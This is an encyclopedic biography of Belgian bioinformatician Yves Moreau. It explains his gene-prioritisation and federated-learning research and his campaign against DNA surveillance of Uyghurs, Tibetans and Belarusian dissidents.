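# Yves Moreau: from disease genetics to a campaign against surveillance research

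## Moreau's education, university post and companies

Yves Moreau is a Belgian engineer and a full professor at KU Leuven, a Dutch-speaking university. His field is bioinformatics, the use of computation and statistics to analyse biological data such as DNA sequences. Most of his research aims to find the genes behind rare inherited diseases or to predict which compounds might make useful drugs. Since the mid-2010s he has also campaigned against mass DNA collection and against published research that supports the surveillance of minorities, especially in China. Several journals have retracted papers after he complained about them.

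Moreau's campaign grew out of his medical work. He spent nearly two decades working with doctors who treat genetic disorders, and he had to fit his algorithms to ethical rules that those doctors had spent years developing, according to *Yves Moreau*, the Einstein Foundation's profile of him for a prize he won in 2023. He therefore knew what a hospital must do before it may use a patient's DNA. For a long time he took no public stand on the subject, and he told the foundation that he had been "happy to live in a protected bubble" and solve hard mathematical problems. That changed in 2015, when a colleague sent him a news story about Kuwait's plan to take DNA from everyone in the country, and he helped to defeat the plan.

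When Moreau turned to China, he found that researchers there were publishing studies of DNA from Uyghurs and Tibetans in ordinary international journals. As a professor in Belgium, he had no influence over Chinese police databases, but he had some over journals, because their editors could enforce ethical rules. By 2021, when he spoke to a reporter for Radio Free Asia's *Researcher concerned about ‘unethical’ Chinese police and Uyghur DNA research*, he was regularly pressing editors for retractions.

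### Genes, DNA profiles and consent

DNA is a long molecule that carries information as a sequence of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. A gene is a segment of that sequence from which a cell makes a protein. The cell first copies the gene into a messenger molecule, RNA, and then builds the protein from the copy, as Moreau, De Smet and colleagues explained in *Functional Bioinformatics of Microarray Data* (2002). The cell reads the copy three letters at a time, and each triplet stands for one building block of the protein.

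A variant is a place where one person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. Everyone has millions of them and most do no harm, but one wrong letter can cause disease. In the lecture slides *Twenty years bioinformatics*, Moreau gives the example of a patient from Leuven with a T in place of a C in the gene PACS1. This changes the triplet CGG to TGG, so the protein gets the building block tryptophan instead of arginine.

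To find a change like that, a laboratory needs the patient's genome sequence, a readout of all of the person's DNA, about three billion letters, or at least the parts that contain genes. A DNA profile contains much less information. Police laboratories usually make one by counting the repeats at about twenty places where a short string of letters repeats. The resulting list of numbers has very little medical use, but it differs between almost any two people, so it can link a person to a bloodstain. Because close relatives share many of the numbers, a profile taken from one man can also lead the police to his brother or son.

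DNA profiles are cheap to produce, and police forces can hold very large numbers of them. In *Yves Moreau Statement for the Record*, testimony for a commission of the US Congress, Moreau (2026) put China's police database at more than 150 million profiles, compared with about 20 million in CODIS, the US database.

Informed consent is a research participant's free agreement to take part in a study, knowing what it involves. A signature alone is not enough, because agreement is not free if the person could not safely have refused. This is the central point of Moreau's argument about Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where most Uyghurs live. In other cases, nobody can show that a donor agreed at all. A summary of one of his talks, re:publica's *Dubious sources*, describes research databases full of DNA data of uncertain origin.

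Journals generally require researchers who study people to declare that they obtained consent and that an ethics committee approved the work. If the declaration is false or worthless, the editor can retract the paper, which means withdrawing it and publishing a notice that gives the reason. The text normally stays online, marked as retracted, so that anyone who follows a citation will see that the journal has withdrawn it. An editor who has doubts but has not reached a decision can publish an expression of concern instead. A retraction does not erase the DNA data behind the paper, and whoever collected the samples may keep them.

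### From control theory to genes

Moreau studied engineering at the Faculté polytechnique de Mons, in French-speaking Belgium, and went to Brown University in the United States on a Fulbright grant in 1992. He took his doctorate at KU Leuven under Joos Vandewalle, an electrical engineer who worked on circuits, signal processing, neural networks and cryptography. KU Leuven's *Joos Vandewalle* lists his thesis as "Dynamical Neural Networks and Composition Networks for System Modeling" (May 1998, 247 pages). The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Yves Moreau* classifies it under systems theory and control.

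A dynamical system is anything whose present state determines how it will change next, such as a swinging pendulum or a chemical reactor. An engineer who wants to control one needs a model, and often has to build it from measurements alone. Moreau and Vandewalle, in *A Lie algebraic approach to dynamical system prediction*, took up a difficulty in doing so. Suppose that an instrument records the state of the system at regular intervals, as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The engineer wants a function F that gives each state from the one before it:

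xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ)

If the equations of the real system can also run backwards, the true F is invertible, meaning that two different states never lead to the same next state. Moreau and Vandewalle showed that the standard ways of approximating F do not guarantee this, so a fitted model may merge two histories that stay separate in the real system, and they proposed an alternative. A chain of invertible functions is always invertible, which is presumably the appeal of the "composition networks" in the thesis title.

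Moreau stayed at the university after his doctorate. According to *Yves Moreau*, his entry in the Flemish research register (researchportal.be), he has been in the STADIUS group of the electrical engineering department (ESAT) since 1 October 1999 and also held an appointment in the department itself between 2001 and 2004. In 2003 he was an assistant professor and held a postdoctoral post from the Flemish research fund. The register now lists 248 publications and 52 projects under his name. He is also vice-chair of the management board of ELIXIR Belgium, the Belgian branch of a European network for biological data. Its page *Yves Moreau Lab* describes his group's work for the branch.

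STADIUS is a research centre whose members call their field mathematical engineering. They apply tools from linear algebra, statistics and optimisation to control, signal processing and data analysis. Researchportal.be's *Dynamical Systems, Signal Processing and Data Analytics (STADIUS)* lists applications including industrial automation, speech, biomedical signals and bioinformatics.

*Bioinformatics*, a long survey by De Moor, Marchal and colleagues (2003) with Moreau as the fourth author, explains why such a group went into genetics. Its first author, Bart De Moor, was another former student of Vandewalle's. According to the survey, the stock of genome sequences was doubling every 18 months, about as fast as computing power. The new measurements were noisy, and biology had too little theory for anyone to calculate the behaviour of a cell from first principles. Researchers had to infer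 a hidden mechanism statistically from poor data, which control engineers had been doing with machines for decades. De Moor and his colleagues warned that a trained biologist would find their chapter on biology "hopelessly naïve".

The microarray drew them in, a small slide that carries probes for thousands of genes and measures how active each gene is in a sample of cells. Over a series of experiments, each gene yields a row of numbers that an engineer can treat much like a signal. Moreau and colleagues first grouped the genes whose activity rose and fell together. Older methods tended to force every gene into a group, including genes that had no part in the process, so the Leuven engineers wrote a method that looked for small, tight groups. They then searched the DNA in front of the grouped genes for short patterns that occurred more often than expected by chance, because such patterns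 act as gene switches.

In his slides, Moreau places this search for switches at the start of his career in bioinformatics. Work on patients with rare disorders present from birth came next, followed by drug discovery.

### Data4S and Cartagenia

Moreau's first company, Data4S, was unrelated to genetics. It grew out of Herman Verrelst's doctoral research, under De Moor and Vandewalle, on finding complex patterns in very large data sets. Verrelst, De Moor, Stan De Schepper and Moreau wanted to see whether the work would sell, and founded Data4S as a KU Leuven spin-off in 2000. Verrelst later told the university newspaper, Campuskrant, that the founders had made a typical beginners' mistake by wanting to do too much (*Gemma Frisiusfonds voor prille spin-offs bestaat tien jaar*, 2007).

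They settled on fraud, money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The company sold and supported software that searched bank accounts for suspicious patterns of behaviour. Its customers were banks, investigators and, according to Finextra's report on a second investment round of €1.75 million, *Akkermans takes chair as Data4s secures funding*, telecom operators. Data4S also put money into the laboratory, since De Moor and colleagues named it among the contract partners for their 2003 survey.

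Data4S was thus a kind of monitoring business, and Moreau had helped to build a monitoring tool before he began his campaign. He does not think monitoring is always wrong. The Einstein Foundation describes him as "no privacy purist" and reports that he accepts the use of DNA data to track down criminals. He wants democratic societies to decide openly how far monitoring should go.

The company joined its largest competitor, the Irish firm Norkom, in 2004. KU Leuven's *Spin-off & Start-up bedrijven* dates the takeover to 2006, but the press coverage it lists is from November 2004, which agrees with Verrelst's account. BAE Systems, the British defence company, bought Norkom in 2011 and merged it with NetReveal, a fraud-detection business it already owned, according to BAE Systems Detica's *Launch of Detica NetReveal OnDemand for Financial Services Organisations Across the Globe*.

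Most short biographies of Moreau follow Data4S only as far as BAE Systems. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Yves Moreau*, issued for the hearing in April 2026, still describes the company as "now part of BAE Systems", which is out of date. BAE agreed in July 2022 to sell NetReveal to an American software company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire’s Tech Firm to Buy BAE Fraud-Detection Arm NetReveal* (2022). The buyer, SymphonyAI (2022), announced on 31 October that the sale was complete.

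Cartagenia was much closer to his research. It started in 2008 as a joint project of the electrical engineering department and the Center for Human Genetics at Leuven's university hospital, with Verrelst as chief executive. At the time, genetics laboratories were adopting a new test that uses microarrays to find missing or extra stretches of chromosome. According to KU Leuven's *Spin-offs*, Cartagenia first aimed to help those laboratories store and interpret the results.

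Sequencing made the need greater, because a patient's genome contains far more variants than anyone can check by hand, and perhaps one or two of them explain the illness. The company's main product, Cartagenia Bench, let a laboratory filter out variants unlikely to matter. According to Agilent's *Cartagenia Bench Lab*, a geneticist could then compare the remaining ones with the patient's symptoms, other laboratories' findings and the ways the disorder might be inherited. The software also kept a record of each step, which a hospital needs to base a diagnosis on the result.

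Agilent Technologies, a Californian maker of laboratory equipment, bought Cartagenia in a deal the two firms announced in May 2015. Cartagenia became a unit of Agilent's genomics and diagnostics group, as BioVox reported in *Silicon Valley’s Agilent Technologies buys Cartagenia*. By then, more than 100 sites in the United States, Europe and Australia had signed up with Cartagenia, according to Fierce Biotech's *Agilent bolsters presence in clinical lab software sector with Cartagenia buyout*.

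### Prizes, teaching and public debate

The International Society for Computational Biology, the field's main scholarly society, elected Moreau a Fellow in 2018 for his contributions to computational biology and bioinformatics. Later honours also recognised his campaign. On 14 November 2023 the Einstein Foundation (2023) in Berlin named him the individual winner of its Award for Promoting Quality in Research. He received €200,000 of the €500,000 total, and the rest went to an American initiative for transparency in social science and a project by early-career researchers in Germany.

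The foundation cited his algorithms for protecting privacy and his advocacy of ethical standards in the use of human DNA data. Michel Cosnard, a computer scientist on the jury, praised him for linking research on DNA and artificial intelligence with "ethics, integrity, and human rights". He was a slightly unusual choice for a prize about research quality, which more often means statistics and reproducibility. The choice implies that a technically sound study can still be bad research if the researchers obtained their samples wrongly.

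UCLouvain, the French-speaking university that separated from KU Leuven decades ago, gave Moreau an honorary doctorate on 27 February 2025. UCLouvain's *Doctorats honoris causa* (2024) mentions his work on disease genes, his companies and his opposition to surveillance societies. Another of the year's four recipients was Joanna Bryson, who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence.

Moreau said he would use the money from the Einstein Foundation to change the culture of data science. He is also trying to change it through a course on the ethics of big data that he teaches to engineering students at KU Leuven. He told the foundation that European engineers learn to solve problems but get very little training in thinking about their role in society. He thinks students conclude that ethics is secondary if a faculty brings in an outside lecturer now and then, and that they will listen more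 readily to someone with a technical background. The argument has some force, but an engineer who teaches ethics without philosophers or lawyers may miss what they already know.

Outside the university, Moreau takes part in Carta Academica, a network of Belgian academics who contribute to public debate. There and in the press, he also comments on subjects other than China. His website includes his comments on the possible military uses of a European research project with an Israeli company, and on a revival of eugenic ideas in universities. He also raised this revival at a meeting of the Belgian Society for Human Genetics, where he urged geneticists to answer people who misuse their findings to make claims about differences between human groups.

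## His methods for finding disease genes and protecting patient data

A genetic study of a rare disease seldom leads straight to one gene. Doctors may find, for example, that several patients lack the same stretch of a chromosome, but that stretch can contain tens or hundreds of genes. A laboratory can test only a few of them, because testing each one may require switching it off in cells or animals to see what goes wrong. Gene prioritisation ranks the candidate genes by how likely each is to cause the disease, so that the laboratory can test the most likely ones first.

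Moreau and his colleagues in Leuven built a program for this called Endeavour. *Gene prioritization through genomic data fusion* (Aerts, Lambrechts and colleagues, 2006; Moreau was the last author) explains how it works. The method is based on the observation that genes behind the same disease tend to resemble one another. In two large databases, such genes share up to 80% of their annotations, which are labels that describe what a gene or its protein does. A candidate that resembles the known genes is therefore worth testing early.

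### How Endeavour ranks genes

The user first gives Endeavour a training set, a list of genes known to be involved in the disease or a related one. The program collects data on these genes from about ten sources, including published abstracts, measurements of gene activity, lists of proteins that bind to each other, and protein sequences.

It then compares every candidate with the training set, separately for each source. For gene activity, it averages the profiles of the training genes and calculates how closely the candidate's profile correlates with that average. For annotations, it finds the labels that are unusually common in the training set and scores a candidate higher if it has them. For sequences, it takes the candidate's closest match to any training gene.

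Genomic data fusion combines several kinds of biological data into one ranking or prediction. Endeavour ranks genes separately for each data source, then merges the rankings, which often disagree. Because it merges rankings rather than raw data, it can use both text and numbers. A laboratory can also add its own source.

To merge the rankings, the program turns each position into a rank ratio, the position divided by the number of candidates. A gene that comes 10th out of 100 has a ratio of 0.10. Aerts and colleagues used order statistics, a branch of probability that deals with random numbers sorted by size, to combine each gene's ratios instead of averaging them. They calculated how likely a gene would be to do at least this well if every ranking were random. The result, Q, is lower for a stronger candidate.

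With two sources, call the better ratio r₁ and the worse one r₂. A random gene does at least as well if both its ratios are no higher than r₂ and at least one is no higher than r₁. The chance that both are no higher than r₂ is r₂². This includes cases where both lie between r₁ and r₂, which have a probability of (r₂ − r₁)² and don't count. Subtracting them gives:

Q = r₂² − (r₂ − r₁)² = 2r₁r₂ − r₁²

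The general formula in the 2006 article reduces to the same expression for two sources. Here it is for two genes out of 100 candidates:

| | Position in source 1 | Position in source 2 | Average ratio | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 10th | 20th | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| Gene B | 1st | 90th | 0.455 | 0.0179 |

Gene A has the better average, but Endeavour would put gene B first, because one very strong source can outweigh consistent, moderate support from several. This makes some sense in genetics, where a gene may rank poorly only because a database has little information on it. But a coincidence in one source can also push the wrong gene up the list.

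The danger shrinks as the number of sources grows. With ten sources, a gene that comes first out of 100 in one and last in the other nine has a Q of about 0.096. A gene that comes 50th in all ten has a Q of about 0.001, so it ranks well above the first gene. But the calculation treats the sources as independent, and biological databases often draw on the same published papers.

An earlier formula for Q took too much computation to use with more than 12 sources, so Aerts and colleagues replaced it with a much faster one. They then converted each Q into an approximate probability, using a curve fitted for the number of sources used to calculate it. This lets the program compare a gene that appears in every database with one that appears in only a few.

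### Tests on known genes, cells and zebrafish

For the main test, Aerts and colleagues used 627 genes already linked to 29 diseases. They removed one gene at a time from its training set, hid it among 99 random genes and tested whether Endeavour could find it. They did the same with 76 genes from three biological pathways (groups of genes that work together) and, as a control, with sets of random genes.

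They scored the results by the area under a curve (AUC), which is 100% if the hidden gene always comes first and about 50% if the ranking is random. Endeavour scored 86.6% for disease genes, 89.9% for pathway genes and 48.4% for the random sets. On average, the hidden gene came about 10th out of 100.

A test on known genes can be too easy, because the paper that announced a discovery may be among the abstracts the program uses. When the researchers left out the literature, the score for disease genes fell to 80.5%. They also tested ten recently discovered genes that each cause a disease on their own, using only literature from at least a year before the discovery. The correct gene ranked 13th on average out of 200 neighbouring genes. The ranks ranged from first for a heart-muscle disease gene to 50th for LRRK2, a Parkinson's disease gene on which there was no earlier literature. Six genes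 that only raise the risk of a common disease ranked 40th on average. These results probably still overstate the program's accuracy somewhat, since the researchers applied the date limit to the literature but not to the other databases.

Laboratory experiments gave evidence that did not depend on old discoveries. In one, the team looked for genes whose activity changes as a line of human blood cells matures. They started with 100 candidates from another program. Activity changed more than threefold in two of that program's top 20 genes, compared with eight of the top 20 after Endeavour reordered the list.

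The zebrafish experiment concerned DiGeorge syndrome, a disorder present from birth that affects the face and other parts of the body. Most patients lack a particular piece of chromosome 22, but some lack a neighbouring piece with 58 genes, and nobody knew which of those genes mattered. Endeavour ranked the 58 genes using four different training sets related to the syndrome. Aerts and colleagues wrote that the gene YPEL1 always came first, but in their table it ranked first with two sets, second with one and third with the other. With unrelated training sets, its average rank was 16th.

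The team then blocked production of the YPEL1 protein in zebrafish embryos. The embryos developed small, malformed jaws, and some had no jaw cartilage. YPEL1 therefore matters for head development, at least in fish. It remained unclear whether losing YPEL1 causes the human syndrome. The team tested only its top candidate in fish, so the experiment also didn't show how many of the other 57 genes would have produced a similar defect.

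### From genes to variants

Filtering software such as Cartagenia's could shorten the list of variants found by sequencing a patient's DNA, but several thousand could remain even after a laboratory had discarded those that also occur in healthy people. *eXtasy* (Sifrim, Popovic and colleagues, 2013) went further by ranking the variants. It considered only single-letter changes that replace one building block of a protein with another, as in the PACS1 example.

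Existing tools estimated whether such a change would damage the protein. They correctly classified most common variants as harmless, but they also flagged many rare variants that do not cause disease. Only 20% to 23% of the variants they flagged in the test caused disease. Sifrim and colleagues suspected that many of the others did slight damage unrelated to the patient's illness.

eXtasy therefore combines evidence about the variant with evidence about the gene. According to a review, *Phenotype-driven strategies for exome prioritization of human Mendelian disease genes* (2015), the program takes ten measures of how damaging the variant is and an estimate of whether a person can manage with one working copy of the gene. It adds an Endeavour score for how well the gene fits the patient's symptoms. A random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees whose results the program combines,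 turns all this into one score. Sifrim and colleagues trained it on known disease-causing variants and rare harmless ones, and it clearly outperformed the older tools.

Both programs favour well-studied genes, because these have more abstracts, annotations and recorded interactions for a program to match. Endeavour reduces this bias by using sources that exist for every gene, such as sequence, but can't remove it. When Aerts and colleagues wrote, only 63% of genes had any entry in Gene Ontology, one of the main annotation databases.

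Sifrim and colleagues measured the effect by training eXtasy only on variants published before 2000 and testing it on later discoveries. It performed slightly worse on more recent ones but still beat the older tools in every year. They concluded that their main test had overestimated eXtasy's performance and that this stricter test underestimated it because it left much less training data. They expected results close to the main test for new variants in known disease genes, and results between those of the two tests for genes new to the disease. The bias matters because families whose illness comes from a gene that nobody has studied have the most to gain from a new method.

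### Macau and drug discovery

Moreau's group also worked on a similar shortage of information in drug discovery. A company that wants to know how strongly its compounds act on many proteins can arrange its results in a table with a row for each compound and a column for each protein, but most of the cells will be empty because nobody has done the experiments.

*Macau* (Simm, Arany and colleagues, 2015) filled the gaps by matrix factorisation, a method also used to predict how viewers will rate films. The program gives each compound and each protein a short list of numbers. It predicts a measurement by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and it chooses the numbers so that its predictions come close to the known measurements. If a compound has the list (2, 1) and a protein has (1, 3), the predicted value is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. In most of the group's experiments,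 each list had 30 numbers.

The difficulty comes with a new compound that has no measurements at all, because its list could then be anything. Macau uses the compound's chemical structure to make a first estimate:

uᵢ = μ + βᵀxᵢ + a random deviation

Here uᵢ is the list for compound i, μ is the average list and xᵢ records which chemical fragments the compound contains. The table of weights β, which the program works out from the data, gives the effect of each fragment. Without measurements, the prediction depends entirely on structure. As measurements accumulate, the prediction depends more on them and less on structure. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best one, and a chemist can see how uncertain a prediction is.

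Simm and colleagues tested Macau on a public table of 15,073 compounds and 346 proteins, in which only about 1% of the compound-protein pairs had a measurement. Macau predicted hidden values much more accurately than factorisation without the chemical information. Adding a second, related type of measurement improved the predictions further. They also ran Macau on data from the drug company Janssen, with more than 1.8 million compounds and tens of millions of measurements. They reported only the running time for this data, so the test showed that Macau could handle industrial quantities of data but not how useful its predictions were.

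Moreau's group has since moved on from these programs to neural networks and to data that it cannot gather in one place. His ten latest publications in the Flemish research register, researchportal.be, all date from 2025. They include a neural network for interpreting genomes in complex diseases, a study of inflammatory bowel disease and a method for correcting errors in the sequencing of DNA fragments from blood. Three others deal with private or federated data, including one on predicting disability in multiple sclerosis from hospital records. In October 2025 the group began a project on synthetic human genomes.

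### Federated learning

Hospitals often cannot hand over their patients' records, even for research that might help those patients. One way around this is federated learning, in which partners train a shared model by exchanging computed results while each keeps its own data.

Moreau explained the idea with an example in his *Statement for the Record for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026). Several medical centres want to know the average weight of everyone in a study. Each centre sends only its number of participants and the sum of their weights. Suppose three centres report 100 participants weighing 7,000 kg in total, 50 weighing 3,600 kg and 250 weighing 18,200 kg. The coordinator divides the combined weight of 28,800 kg by the 400 participants and gets an average of 72 kg, without seeing any individual's weight.

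Moreau warned that this protection weakens when partners repeat the exercise for many variables or train a complex model. Even in the simple example, if the hospital with 50 patients adds one more to the study and then reports 51 patients weighing 3,690 kg in total, anyone who has both reports can work out that the new patient weighs 90 kg.

His group took part in a much larger test, the MELLODDY project, in which ten drug companies trained a shared model over three years with European funding. The companies' records of which compounds affect which proteins were trade secrets, mostly without patent protection. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* (2021) explains that even a list of similar compounds at two companies could reveal too much. Together, the companies had more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million compounds, according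 to the project's main results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022).

The Leuven group provided SparseChem, the neural network on which the partners built the shared model. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022), co-authored by Moreau, describes how the partners divided the network in two. All ten companies trained a common "trunk", which turns a compound's structure into a set of numbers. Each company also had a private "head" that used those numbers to predict the results of its own experiments, so no company had to reveal what its experiments measured.

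In each round, every company calculated how the trunk should change to fit its data better. Sending this update undisguised was unsafe, because an attacker who had it could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether the company had used a particular compound. The partners therefore disguised their updates with secure aggregation. In a simple version with two companies, one adds a secret number to its update and the other subtracts the same number, so the secret cancels out when the server adds the updates. MELLODDY added a further secret that the companies knew but the server didn't, so the server couldn't read even the total.

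A company could still find out that someone in the group had used a compound, though not which partner. If one partner left, comparing the results from before and after could reveal that it had used the compound, just as comparing two reports can reveal one patient's weight. Oldenhof and colleagues proposed a legal remedy, under which companies could join or leave only in groups. They rejected a stronger mathematical protection, differential privacy, because it made the predictions too inaccurate.

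All ten companies got better models, but the gains were small. The shared model typically closed 4% of the gap to a perfect score when sorting compounds into active and inactive, and 2% when estimating how active they were. If a company's own model scored 0.70 out of 1, closing 4% of the gap would raise it to 0.712. The range of compounds for which the model could make confident predictions grew by 10%, or by a median of 12% according to a later review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026). Gains were larger for experiments on safety and on how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, where failures are expensive. Adding more data kept helping, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

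The results were good enough for the approach to spread. Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models in exchange for training on their data, and five companies are running a pilot for drugs such as antibodies, according to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (2026). *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* (2026) reports that the European Union is testing a federated system for exchanging health care data across borders. The stakes are higher for patients, because they usually have to trust the hospital to negotiate a contract, inspect the code and refuse to take part if necessary, while the ten companies in MELLODDY could do this themselves.

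### Privacy risks and the cost of regulation

Moreau thinks a leaked genome is a special problem because its owner can never replace it, and because researchers can sometimes identify someone from the sequence alone. He therefore does not accept that removing the name makes a genome anonymous. He also thinks people worry too little about ordinary medical records. In his 2026 statement, he argued that a leak about someone's mental health or an infection can do more immediate harm than a leaked genome.

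He considered two other ways to protect such data besides federated learning. One is a controlled platform, where approved researchers log in and work on the data under supervision. He regards this as the most mature approach, but some data from UK Biobank, a health study of half a million volunteers, had just appeared for sale on the Chinese website Alibaba. UK Biobank promised to automatically check everything that leaves its platform. Moreau replied that a dishonest researcher could hide individual records inside what looked like ordinary statistical results, and that nobody would have a practical way to detect them.

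The other is synthetic data, artificial records that have the same statistical patterns as the real ones but do not describe any real person. To protect people properly, the designer may have to add so much noise that the patterns disappear. Researchers may also have to repeat their analysis on the real data to check the result, which defeats the purpose.

Moreau concluded that none of these methods gives an airtight mathematical guarantee, but he still considered them useful. Banks and hospitals also use computer networks that are not perfectly secure. He recommended combining technical protection with contracts, records of who used the data, training and legal penalties, until the risk from likely attackers is acceptably low.

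These extra layers only work if someone can enforce them. BGI, a large Chinese sequencing company, sells a prenatal test called NIFTY worldwide, and its privacy policy allows it to keep data that it has "anonymised". A hospital can require BGI to delete the data, but it would struggle to detect a secret copy, and the company's managers may fear the Chinese state more than a foreign court. Moreau called the risk of using BGI's sequencing services unacceptable.

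He nevertheless wants genomic research to continue, because targeted cancer drugs, newborn screening and better prenatal tests depend on it. He compared the privacy risk to the risk of an allergic reaction in a clinical trial, which doctors try to reduce as far as they can without cancelling the trial. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because doctors can treat most reactions, but nobody can undo the leak of a genome, which also reveals information about the person's relatives.

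His argument about regulation is more specific to universities. A drug company can add the cost of extra rules to the price of its product. An academic loses research time to them, and a scientist who publishes less may lose the next grant. Moreau expects that many would give up human data and study animals instead, or apply their skills in artificial intelligence to another field. Discoveries would take longer to reach patients. He wrote of the research system, "We cannot afford to break it while trying to fix it." He gave no figures for how many scientists would leave, and some rules take up much less time than others, so his argument supports careful regulation more than light regulation.

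## His campaign against mass DNA collection

In 2015 Kuwait announced that it would take DNA from every citizen, resident and visitor. Accounts differ on when Moreau got involved. The Intercept's *Mass Resignations at Scientific Journal Over Ethically Fraught China Genetics Papers* and the Einstein Foundation both date his campaign from 2015, but Nature's *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted* (2024), a profile by Dyani Lewis, reports that he learned of the programme in 2016.

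Moreau urged the European Society of Human Genetics to oppose the law publicly, which it did in September 2016. The press covered the story, and the Kuwaiti parliament repealed the law a year later. Moreau told Nature that he felt like a gambler who had bet everything on seven and won. Others also campaigned against the law, so it is hard to say how much he contributed to its repeal.

### Xinjiang and the 2019 article

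In 2016, Moreau learned that Xinjiang authorities were taking DNA from people as part of passport registration. He offered his expertise to the China team at Human Rights Watch. In 2017 the organisation reported that police across China were making people with no connection to any crime give blood, and were storing their DNA profiles in databases that officers could search nationally. In Xinjiang they collected the blood under the guise of a health programme, according to Human Rights Watch's *Complicated Legacies* (2021).

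Police do not need a DNA sample from everyone, because relatives share genetic markers. Profiles from 2% to 5% of a population can be enough to put all of it under surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Genetics specialist calls for crack down on DNA databases and biometric companies*, which summarises Moreau's 2019 article in Nature. Markers on the Y chromosome make this easier because a father passes that chromosome to his sons almost unchanged, so one man's profile also points to his brothers, his paternal uncles and their sons. Chinese police have sampled men across the country to build family trees that cover the rest.

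In the 2019 article, Moreau asked investors to sell their shares in companies that support abuses, as Goldman Sachs had done with the Chinese camera maker Hikvision. He asked governments to control exports of DNA equipment, much as the United States already restricted sales of fingerprint technology. He also wanted scientists to affirm that the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research on people, applies to biometric data (bodily measurements that can identify a person, such as DNA or a face).

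Moreau called police use of DNA "legitimate" under strict safeguards and oversight, but warned that such uses spread easily, citing the addition of immigrants' profiles to the US database. He objects to collecting DNA from people whom nobody suspects of anything. This leaves open how large a database of real suspects should be allowed to grow, which is the harder question in most democracies.

### The companies that sell DNA equipment

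American and European companies led the market for DNA equipment in 2019, so Moreau thought pressure on them could work. The most important machine in a police laboratory is the genetic analyser, which uses an electric field to draw fragments of DNA through a hair-thin tube. Shorter fragments arrive first, so the laboratory can use the arrival time to work out a fragment's length and therefore how many repeats it contains. The laboratory also needs a supply of chemical kits that copy the right stretches of DNA.

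Thermo Fisher Scientific, an American company, sold both in China. It boasted that it had "already helped to build the world's largest DNA database", according to The Strategist's *Genomic surveillance*. It also said that it had created two of its kits to meet the Chinese police ministry's need for tests suited to the country's ethnic make-up. Biometric Update's *Thermo Fisher and American genetics expert awaken to misuse of DNA technology* reported that China brought in about a tenth of the company's $20.9 billion revenue in 2017.

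When Human Rights Watch wrote to Thermo Fisher in 2017, the company replied that it could not monitor how customers used all its products. In 2019, after two years of pressure from Uyghur activists and members of the US Congress, it stopped selling to the police in Xinjiang.

DNA equipment from American firms continued to reach the Xinjiang police. In 2021 the New York Times obtained ten contracts, along with government procurement documents, for sales of equipment made by Thermo Fisher and Promega. Mind Matters' *U.S.-Made DNA ID Equipment Is Being Sold to Xinjiang's Police* (2021) links the story to Moreau's research and to his call for stricter enforcement. Public tenders are a good source for this kind of research because police must describe the equipment they want in order to get bids.

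In 2022 the Canadian research group Citizen Lab estimated that the authorities had taken DNA from as many as 1.2 million Tibetans since 2016, and reporters found that the Tibetan police had bought Thermo Fisher kits, according to The Scientist's *Thermo Fisher DNA Collection Kits Purchased by Police in Tibet*. The company announced on 5 January 2024 that it would stop those sales as well, citing "a number of factors" that it did not name.

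In *US Company Must Stop Supplying China's Regime DNA Surveillance Tech* (2024), Maya Wang, then acting China director at Human Rights Watch, and Moreau welcomed the decision but called it inadequate. They argued that because the police collect DNA all over China, the company should stop selling identification products to all police forces, courts and forensic genetics laboratories in the country until independent auditors can check its customers and publish their findings. Forensic genetics is the study and use of DNA to identify people, mainly for police and courts. A regional ban is easy to evade because a laboratory in another province can buy the same kit. A national ban would also cut off laboratories that investigate ordinary murders and rapes, a drawback Wang and Moreau did not discuss.

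A more recent report by Moreau examines a Chinese analyser called the GA118. According to the summary on his website, researchers at the police ministry first developed the machine, and it has kept pace with Thermo Fisher's over two generations of hardware. Moreau traced the same chassis to at least four other organisations, one of them under US sanctions for conduct linked to surveillance in Xinjiang. If the police can buy an equivalent machine in China, a foreign company that withdraws ends its own involvement but may not slow them down much.

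Moreau has also reported on Belarus, a smaller country where pressure on suppliers could matter more. Its national forensic laboratory has used Thermo Fisher analysers since 2013. Police there take DNA from political prisoners and from the families of people who have fled. According to RFE/RL's *Belarusian State Quietly Builds Dissident DNA Database*, they drove to the village where one exiled journalist's mother lived to get a saliva sample, and told her it would help identify her son if something happened to him. In August 2026 the head of the state forensic committee confirmed that the committee wanted a law requiring all Belarusians to give samples.

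Uladzimer Zhyhar, who represents a group of former members of the Belarusian security services, doubts that the database would help with political persecution, since the authorities invent the evidence in such cases anyway. He also recalled a 20-year-old murder that was solved with DNA from a cigarette butt. His doubt is reasonable about trials, but police also use DNA to find people, and a visit to someone's mother to collect DNA can frighten a family even if the sample is never useful. The committee's chief expert has said that a database works at full capacity when it holds DNA from 40% of the population, according to Reform.news' *Belarus Plans to Adopt Law on DNA Registration*. That is far above Moreau's figure of 2% to 5%, although the expert accepted that 5% has some effect.

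### BGI and the Chinese military

Moreau has been more cautious than many critics about BGI, the sequencing company whose prenatal test he considers an unacceptable privacy risk. Press reports have linked the company to the People's Liberation Army and to DNA profiling in Xinjiang. In *Taking a Bigger Byte*, his testimony for the US congressional commission, Moreau (2026) confirmed the Xinjiang link, through a subsidiary called FGI. But he added that BGI did not seem to be among the leading suppliers there, and that Thermo Fisher, Promega and several Chinese firms appeared to be at least as important.

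Moreau found the evidence of BGI's military ties weak. Of 6,935 research articles involving BGI, 25 (about 0.4%) also had authors from the army. Most of these described ordinary medical research with army hospitals. Only two worried him. Both were about how the body adapts to high altitude, which interests the army because Han soldiers fall ill on the Tibetan plateau. Other reports had pointed to BGI's use of the Tianhe supercomputers. Moreau replied that American academics and companies use the Department of Energy's supercomputers without taking part in its nuclear weapons research. He also thought it "a stretch" to say that BGI had developed its prenatal test with the army.

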